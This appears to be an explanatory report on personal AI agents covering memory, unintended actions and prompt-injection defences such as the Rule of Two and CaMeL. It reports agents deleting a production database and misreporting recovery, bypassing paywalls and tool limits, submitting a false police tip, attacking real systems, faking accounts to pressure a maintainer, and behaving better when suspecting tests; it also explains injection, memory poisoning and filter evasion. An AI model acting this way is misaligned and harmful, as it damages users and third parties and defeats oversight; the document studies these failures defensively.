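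In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's memory improved in accuracy over time from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and in factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8% (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). Even with these scores, many answers could still be out of date. Each time the system rewrites its memory, it also extracts information afresh, so it can introduce a new wrong inference while removing an old fact.

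### Live access to accounts and devices

A connector lets the assistant search the user's mailbox, calendar or file store when a request arrives and add the results to the prompt, without having learned anything in advance. If a flight moved ten minutes ago and the airline has emailed the new time, the assistant can already use it. Android users can also let an app read other apps' notifications as they arrive, which can reveal messages and deliveries from services that have no connector.

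Even current information can lead to a wrong conclusion. Woodward warns that Gemini might see hundreds of photos of somebody at a golf course and infer that they love golf, when they go because they love their son, who plays. Gemini may also mishandle changes in relationships, such as a divorce. An old email is still an accurate record of what someone wrote, but the user's circumstances may have changed since then.

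Live access can also involve storage. According to an OpenAI help page quoted in a marketing agency's guide (Digital Applied, 2026), ChatGPT may create "an indexed copy" of a connected Google account and keep it in sync. ChatGPT can also create memories from connected apps in some cases, though certain sensitive sources block this. Disconnecting a mailbox stops future access to it, but past conversations that used the mail remain.

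### Training on one person's data

Fine-tuning builds personal information into the model. A developer might collect emails a user has written and turn them into training examples, each pairing a situation with the reply the user sent. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. Afterwards the model can write in the user's style without examples in the prompt. It may also learn facts from the emails, including some the user would not want it to learn.

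Keeping a separate copy of a large model for every user would be very expensive, so developers can train a small addition instead. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the shared weights alone. For a table of weights W, it trains two much thinner tables, B and A, and uses

W′ = W + BA

when that user is present. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. The provider stores this small file for each user and loads it alongside the shared model.

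This mechanism adapts slowly, since a new fact has no effect until the next round of training. It also makes a fact hard to remove. Software can find and delete a saved note because it is a separate record. Training on an email instead makes tiny changes to a large number of weights, which the model also uses for grammar, dates and everything else, so a fact like "vegan daughter" has no entry of its own to erase.

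Developers can try "unlearning", further training that makes the model less likely to produce the fact. But this can damage related knowledge, and it is hard to prove that no wording of a question will make the model produce the fact again. The dependable method is to retrain the model without the data. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) cites draft guidance in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office acknowledged that erasing data may require a developer to retrain or delete the model.

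Removing what a model has learned about a user is much easier when that information is stored in a per-user addition, because the provider can delete the whole file or retrain it on the remaining data at modest cost. Removal is hardest when a fact has entered the weights that all users share.

### How the five compare

| Mechanism | Shapes | What the user can see | How to correct it | How to delete it | Speed |
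|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Prompt | Every word | Edit the text | Delete the text | Next conversation |
| Saved facts | Prompt | Usually a list or summary | Edit the entry or tell the assistant | Delete the entry and the chat it came from | Next conversation |
| Past conversations | Prompt | The chats, but not always what the system takes from them | Tell the assistant, and hope it finds the correction | Delete the chats and anything derived from them | Once software has processed the chat |
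| Live access | Prompt | The original mail and files | Correct the original, or explain it | Disconnect the account, then delete copies, memories and chats | Immediate |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Nothing readable | Train again | Delete a per-user file; unlearn or retrain shared weights | After a training run |

ChatGPT uses all four of the prompt-based mechanisms, and since May 2026 its default model has drawn on past chats, files and connected Gmail accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Each of OpenAI's dots shares one memory between text messages and the ChatGPT app. Gemini combines remembered chats with information from Google's own apps, which users have to connect themselves. Meta promotes Muse as able to act on details that a user mentioned only once. Users can tell Muse to forget things and choose what it may do in each app, but Meta didn't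 explain in the launch announcement how Muse selects or stores what it remembers.

Jarin and colleagues note that companies don't publish the design of their memory systems, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all describe personalisation as information that the assistant looks up or remembers. None of them mentions separate weights for each user. Personal information can still reach the shared weights through ordinary training. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but it excludes data that it accesses directly from connected Google apps. Google doesn't train directly on people's inboxes, but it may use data from apps connected to its search service to improve its products for everyone, including by training models.

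Users can't always see what the prompt-based mechanisms have stored either. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out and that the sources listed under an answer may be incomplete. Jarin and colleagues tested five products in June and July 2026 by planting 83 details about invented people in ordinary conversations. Asking the products directly revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than their memory pages showed, and some details came back even after deletion. Other designs are more open. Mistral AI links each memory its assistant uses to its source, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a business service that stores memories as files and logs which agent and session wrote each one.

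Stanford HAI also recommends that memory systems strictly separate facts the user has stated from those a model has inferred, and let the user see and correct the inferences. The note "User is vegan" would be labelled as a guess from a conversation in April, and an agent could check it before booking a restaurant.

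## Why do agents do things their users did not want?

An unintended action is one that the agent's principal did not want, whether it came from an error, an unclear permission or disregard of a restriction. Attackers cause some of these actions by hijacking an agent with text it reads, but agents also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. There are four main causes, all of which could spoil the licence renewal:

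- The agent misjudges the facts. It takes a private renewal site for the government's and sends it the driver's passport number.
- A permission is broader than the user understood. The driver clicks "always allow" for payments with the £14 fee in mind, and the agent later pays for something else without asking.
- The agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. The page says that nobody can renew online after a change of name, so the agent applies in the old name.
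- The goal or instructions were badly set. The driver asks the agent to "renew anything that's about to expire", and it renews a gym membership the driver meant to drop.

One incident can have several causes, and each may need a different fix. A clearer permission screen may keep users from granting too much access, but it won't stop an agent from working around its limits. Better training might prevent that.

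### A permission broader than the user understood

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale as an experiment. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that within a day Muse had accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the sale. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Robb found out when Muse told him afterwards, and that he then instructed it to check with him before agreeing to any more pickups.

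At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. David Singleton of Meta replied that the company had investigated similar reports and had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb later worked out that he had granted "always allow" permissions when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, where he had stored his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

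So Muse probably had permission to do what it did, but Robb still didn't want it done. "Always allow" lets the agent act without asking, but a user may not realise how many different actions it covers. Robb might well have been happy for Muse to answer every "is this still available?" message. His address had also been fairly harmless in his profile, but it became a risk once software that could read it could also send it to strangers.

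The permission doesn't explain everything. "Yep, I'm here!" would have been false under any setting. When Robb was selling another item, Muse also seems to have suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, even though his instruction was clear this time. Meta acknowledged that error without further comment.

A similar gap between instructions and permissions led to a well-known loss of business data in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his production database, which held real records in live use, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin described this in public posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

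Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction in the agent's prompt. The software around the model still let it delete the database, so the model's compliance was the only protection. Replit responded by separating the databases agents use for development from the live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

Newer models seem less destructive, though they are still far from harmless. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a destructive-action rate of 18% to 25% in certain programming tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had written part of the model's output in advance, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they are still useful for comparing the two models.

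### A restriction treated as an obstacle

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers tests of its Claude models and the company's own everyday use of them. It groups the incidents into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
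- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of the tool Claude used to fetch pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and didn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, it submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them.

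Later that month, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had obtained vote counts from the state of Georgia. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), staff were using Claude to collect public data for a statistics project. Without being asked, it requested a token that opened a dashboard that normally charges for its data. An old version of the state agency's website issued these tokens to visitors. The data were totals, and Anthropic said that Claude had not accessed individual voter records or the registration system.

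It is debatable how much of a barrier Claude crossed. Georgia's secretary of state's office said the information was free on its public Data Hub, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). The website also issued a token to anyone who requested one, so the token requirement was a weak sign that visitors should keep out. But nobody had told Claude to look for a way around the fee, and a careful human assistant would probably have asked first.

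A likely reason for this behaviour is that persistence also makes agents useful. A broken link, a mistyped date and a rule against access can all reach the model as text reporting that a request has failed. Trying another route is the right response only to the first two. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks and their tests don't penalise it for crossing limits, training will favour trying another route every time. The same tendency has appeared in office tasks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task and, during an internal pilot, was aggressive in acquiring login tokens.

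### A badly set goal

The best-known incident in Anthropic's October report began with a very loose assignment. On 18 July 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

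The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks later. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police department said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Submitting a tip is an obvious "example task" on a page that exists to collect tips. Whoever set the assignment had apparently not considered that a random selection of live pages would include some where a made-up submission could do harm. The model is partly to blame, since it could have chosen a harmless task or stopped before submitting, but changing the set-up was the easiest fix. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut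 off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models.

Users also set goals like this, though usually with less at stake. A user who tells an agent to "get my broadband bill down" hasn't said whether it may threaten to cancel, accept a two-year contract or invent a rival offer. A person doing the errand would fill most of these gaps with common sense and knowledge of the user.

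### Misjudged facts in Anthropic's security tests

The most serious documented cases come from tests of hacking ability. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during such exercises. All four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise.

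Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged the facts in an exercise whose fictional target had a similar name to a real company. It found the real company and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was a legitimate target because the exercise network could reach it and the name fitted. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened in four separate runs.

To find out why the models acted as they did, the investigators restarted them partway through their recorded runs, sometimes after editing what the models had seen, and watched what they did next. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This is consistent with the model having falsely assumed that the attack was authorised, but it was still reckless to attack a company it took to be real without checking.

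Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In replays with stronger signs that the internet was real, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

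The investigators also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise the results as coming from a real system. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. Anthropic calls the model's behaviour during the task biased reasoning, meaning it interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing.

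In a third incident, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a full replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once, but when investigators replayed the run, the model went on attacking most of the time. Anthropic has not yet examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, in the same depth.

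### The UK test and its replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026, though it had turned on internet access deliberately. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

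In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's set-up was part of the cause. Cyber Daily reports that a mistake had left the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers also hadn't forbidden manipulating real people, because they hadn't thought a rule against it was necessary with models trained to behave well.

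*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether better information would have changed the outcome. Models on long tasks periodically write a summary of their progress and continue from it. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some replays the model resumed the task, with another program simulating the internet, and in others it answered direct questions about the situation.

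With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section to the summary with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. If low ability alone had caused these mistakes, some should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable models from the same company.

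Other models behaved similarly, though usually less often. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
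| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures may overstate how well these models would behave in other conditions. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not attack, they mainly cited practical barriers, so they might attack more often if it were easier. The newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may not predict its behaviour on a real network. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a behaviour test in only 2% of its runs.

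### How common are such actions?

These cases show that agents take unintended actions, some of them serious, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times, and the keyboard sale is one incident. Nobody has published how many sales Muse has handled, how many went wrong, or how many users failed to notice a mistake.

Reported rates of this behaviour depend largely on which runs are counted. After its first search missed one of the incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 70 million transcripts. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody, whereas AISI's exercise gave it an opportunity, a reason to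 do so and no legitimate way to succeed. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often an agent would overstep in everyday work such as managing someone's email.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of actual use found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or single outputs. A 20-step errand takes at least 20 completions, so at a rate of just under one in 10,000 completions, up to about one such errand in 500 would involve a circumvention. The true rate may be far lower, and many of these incidents would be trivial, but a per-output rate can make an agent look safer than it is over a whole task. Monitoring also counts only the incidents it detects. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too treated the model's claims about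 a simulation as true.

AISI and Anthropic also ran these tests without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, as is usual when testing a model's capabilities. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to see an agent break into a company. But filters built to recognise hacking wouldn't stop an agent from giving out a home address or filling in a police form.

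### Engineering faults or misaligned priorities?

Some observers regard these incidents as mostly ordinary engineering faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* sums up the September cases: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Waseem Ahmed, an engineering manager quoted by IT Brief UK, calls what happened in the AISI test goal-seeking behaviour and objects to the phrase "AI went rogue". In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that view in September and regretted relying so heavily on the model's written statements about its beliefs.

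Fixing the engineering faults would have prevented the harm, because Opus 4.7 could not have deleted anybody's records with the network closed. But a fault in the set-up explains only how a model was able to do harm. To find out why it did, one has to change what the model has been told and see whether its behaviour changes. Correcting a false belief should stop a model that was acting on it, but should make little difference to one that puts finishing the task ahead of avoiding harm.

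| Model | What the replay changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Attacked much less often |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Added stronger signs that the internet was real | Changed little, until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Mythos 5 (AISI) | Added 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider | Attacked in every sample |
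| Mythos 5 (AISI) | Added the same edits and "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attacked in 3 of 25 samples |

On this test, Opus 4.7 mostly fits the engineering view. Mythos 5 does not, because it described the harm correctly when asked and went ahead anyway, which is hard to explain as a mistake about the facts. Anthropic found that unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5, while AISI found that even explicit statements didn't. This may be because the two teams used different scenarios and wrote their edits differently.

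The replays took place in simulations, so a model that doubted an edited statement may have been right to. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the gap between words and actions depends on the question. Six of seven models showed a gap when asked whether an attack would harm real people, but it was clear in only three when they were asked just whether the maintainer was real. The researchers suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic did, and it found no single root cause. Biased reasoning didn't become more common during the training runs it examined, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the researchers' explanation.

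"Misaligned" can also suggest more than the evidence supports. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues a motivation of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. Its September assessment of the four incidents found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to evade oversight. AISI's incident did involve deceiving people with the fake accounts, but this was also done to finish the exercise. The best-supported reading is that Mythos 5 gave too much weight to its task and too little to everyone else.

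Nobody has published comparable replays for the keyboard sale or the Philadelphia tip, and both have simpler explanations in a broad permission and a careless assignment. In everyday errands, those causes and factual errors probably account for most failures. Knowing more about the user would prevent some of them. An agent that knew Robb expected to be asked before it accepted an offer or gave out his address could have checked with him first. More knowledge would not help with an agent like Mythos 5, which already had the relevant facts and attacked anyway. An explicit prohibition stops that kind of agent most of the time, but when it fails, only a limit enforced by software outside the model works.

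## How can a web page or an email redirect an agent?

Anyone who can put text in front of an agent can try to give it orders. The text may be in an email, a web page, a shared document or a product review. If the agent wrongly treats the text as an instruction, this is called a prompt injection. Nobody knows how to rule this out with today's language models, so developers try to make it rarer and to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

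### One stream of text

When a user asks an agent to deal with some email, the model receives one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the tools and, once the agent has opened the mailbox, the emails. Software puts markers between these parts, and developers train the model to follow instructions in only some of them. But the markers are only more text, and the training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the other parts without ruling it out. An instruction in an email can therefore have the same effect as one from the user.

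The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pasted a visitor's text straight into a database command, the database could run a command that the visitor had written. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text, but a language model has no separate channel for untrusted text.

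Telling an agent to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work, because users often want it to do what an email asks. If a user says "Send Anna whatever she needs for the school trip", the agent has to act on the requests in Anna's email. It has to work out which requests the user would want it to carry out, and much of its evidence is text that a stranger may have written.

### A rhyme about tulips

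Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's unread mail, which includes a garden club's newsletter. As a joke, the editor has used white type on a white background to ask any AI that reads the newsletter to end its summary with a rhyme about tulips.

The agent requests the unread messages, and its scaffolding adds them to the prompt. The user can't see the line of white text, but the model receives it like any other sentence. The prompt now contains a request from the user and another from the editor, and the two don't conflict. Unless training has made the model unlikely enough to follow the editor's request, the summary ends with a rhyme.

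The editor needed only the user's email address, not a password or a flaw in the mailbox software. A hostile sender could ask the agent to find and forward a private message, and the agent would already have the tools to do so. This is prompt injection, and the user is usually its victim. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

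### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data this way when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A useful personal agent normally has all three. The agent that renewed the driving licence searched the driver's mailbox, read web pages and old emails by other people, and filled in forms on a website.

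This kind of theft works only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content that can carry the attacker's text, and has a way to send data out. Willison lists attacks that researchers demonstrated on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. He notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the stolen data would have taken.

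But some routes for leaking data are easy to miss. An agent that can't send email can still leak data by opening a web address that contains it, by loading an image from such an address, or by showing the user a link to click. Willison worries most about users who combine tools from different makers, because no single company can then close every route.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of the three within a session, meaning a run that begins with a fresh prompt. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta's third condition is broader than Willison's. It covers any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file, because a hijacked agent can do damage without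 sending anything out.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email agent. The last column below shows what its user would give up.

| What the developer restricts | How the email agent then works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers, including new customers and delivery firms |
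| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no real mail | Nearly everything an email agent is for |
| Changes and outside communication | It writes freely only to trusted recipients, and a person checks other drafts | Replies to anyone new while the user is busy |

These restrictions need care because, for instance, a trusted friend can forward a stranger's email. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant must ask before every booking and may open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, never ones it has built itself. The second limit prevents stolen data from being sent out in a web address. An agent can also change its powers partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently give up outside communication before opening the user's files.

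Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule is poorly suited to agents working in the background. Ten months later the company launched Muse, which works in the background. In the keyboard sale, Muse met all three conditions, and the seller's settings had removed the approval step. Nobody attacked Muse during the sale, but the rule was supposed to prevent an agent from having those powers without supervision.

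### Memory poisoning

The Rule of Two counts an agent's powers within one session because a fresh prompt normally removes any injected text. Memory weakens that protection because an injection can get the agent to save a note, which the software can then put into the prompt of later sessions, even those in which the agent reads nothing from outside.

In June 2026, Microsoft described a hypothetical case based on reports from outside security researchers. A user opens a shared document whose formatting hides instructions for the AI assistant. The assistant processes the document, and nothing seems to happen. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves to its memory what the attacker wanted saved. From then on, the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

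If an agent has memory that lasts between conversations, an attacker can plant a note in it and wait until the user is less alert, rather than having to succeed within one conversation. The saved note may also look like something the user once said, since the document it came from is no longer in the prompt. The attack is hard to trace because anyone who investigates the later conversation will find nothing hostile in it.

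OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with memory switched off so that injections couldn't extract data from it. The company's dots, released 14 months later, do have memory. Microsoft checks memories as its 365 Copilot assistant writes them. Classifiers look for injected instructions and remove them, another check compares each explicit request to save something with what the user asked for, and an audit log records when a memory changes. Microsoft also recommends storing the origin of each memory and checking it again for tampering or staleness before an agent uses it. Microsoft gives no figures for how many attacks these measures stop.

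Someone could also profit from memory poisoning without stealing anything. A shop could write on its web page that assistants should remember the shop as one the user trusts. If an assistant saved that, it could favour the shop months later, when the user asks where to buy a washing machine. No private data would leave the account, so blocking outgoing data wouldn't help. The user would probably never notice, because the recommendation would look like any other personalised advice.

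### Training and filters

Developers who don't want to restrict an agent's powers can try to make injections fail more often. One method is to train the model on documents that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the product, reports uneven results as of July 2025. Tested without its other protections, the model resisted 99.5% of attacks on artificial web pages. In its visual browser, it ignored 95% of the irrelevant instructions that human testers had devised. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI agent.

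A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks what the agent is about to read or do and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Willison is deeply suspicious of commercial filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because that rate is not good enough in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the text until a version gets past the filter.

Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models give some idea of how much each layer contributes. The attacker was an automated program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against the models alone, 13.8% of attacks succeeded for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards around the models cut these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%. In this test, the safeguards reduced successful attacks more than the better model did, but neither eliminated them.

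Adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attacks to get around it, have defeated many published defences. A good score against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts. The 2026 figures below are for Anthropic's models, which have the most detailed published results. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reported those for Claude Opus 5. The Claude Fable 5 figure comes from a blog post by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

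| Model | Setting | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Programming | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through the screen | 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Fable 5 (June) | Programming | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
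| Opus 5 (July) | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a constrained programming environment, but when it worked through a screen, an attacker who could keep trying usually succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time. In fact, 200 attempts did so only 78.6% of the time, so attacks must have nearly always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

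Later models are harder to hijack. On Gray Swan's test, the hijacking rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

The 0% for web browsing is impressive, but it doesn't mean browser attacks no longer work. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, seeing no successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for methods the scenarios don't include. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

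A low success rate also offers less protection when attackers can make many attempts at little cost. If one email in a thousand hijacked the agent that read it, emailing a million agents would hijack 1,000 of them. The successes would probably cluster, because millions of people use the same few models and wording that works on one person's agent may well work on another's.

In about the middle of 2026, people choosing between agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google couldn't tell from the companies' published results which was hardest to hijack. VentureBeat's survey of those results found that Anthropic had tested for injection in four settings. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connectors. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

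### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, a different approach that doesn't depend on a model recognising an injection. Willison (2025) explains the design, which extends one of his ideas, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send photos of a boiler to the plumber, at the address in the plumber's last email.

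1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the plumber's last email, extract the address, find the photos, send them.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which can read the email but has no tools.
3. The software labels every piece of data with its origin. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
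4. Before sending anything, the software checks the user's policy. If the address is already on a trusted list, the photos go out. If it isn't, the software asks the user.

The planning model never reads the email, so injected text can't add a step to the program. The text could still make the second model return the attacker's address. Willison's original two-model design from 2023 had no protection against that. CaMeL's labels and policy check are meant to catch it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines an agent to certain systems. If a sandbox permits email, an injection can get data out in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents and the address came from.

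Later tests of CaMeL had mixed results. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time against any tested model using CaMeL, compared with up to 50.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on, and found that CaMeL reduced their success rate only from 49.1% to 23.1%. One reason was a software fault that dropped the "untrusted" label when the second model extracted a value. Fixing the fault should help, but a sound design can still fail if it is implemented incorrectly.

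CaMeL also makes agents slower and less useful. *AutoDojo* found that agents using it completed between 26% and 67% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% with no defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on a typical task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent. A filter that cleans up tool results gave similar or better security with about half the undefended agent's input. But that comparison used a standard benchmark, and an attacker who adapted to the filter might do much better.

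Much of the lost usefulness comes from planning before reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planning model has to write a program to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. CaMeL performed reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output format. Writing these descriptions is a modest, one-off job for a fixed set of business tools. The open web is harder, because pages have no common format and an agent often needs to change its plan after reading one. The licence agent should stop when it learns that nobody can renew online after a change of name, but a program written in advance will stop only if the planner foresaw the problem.

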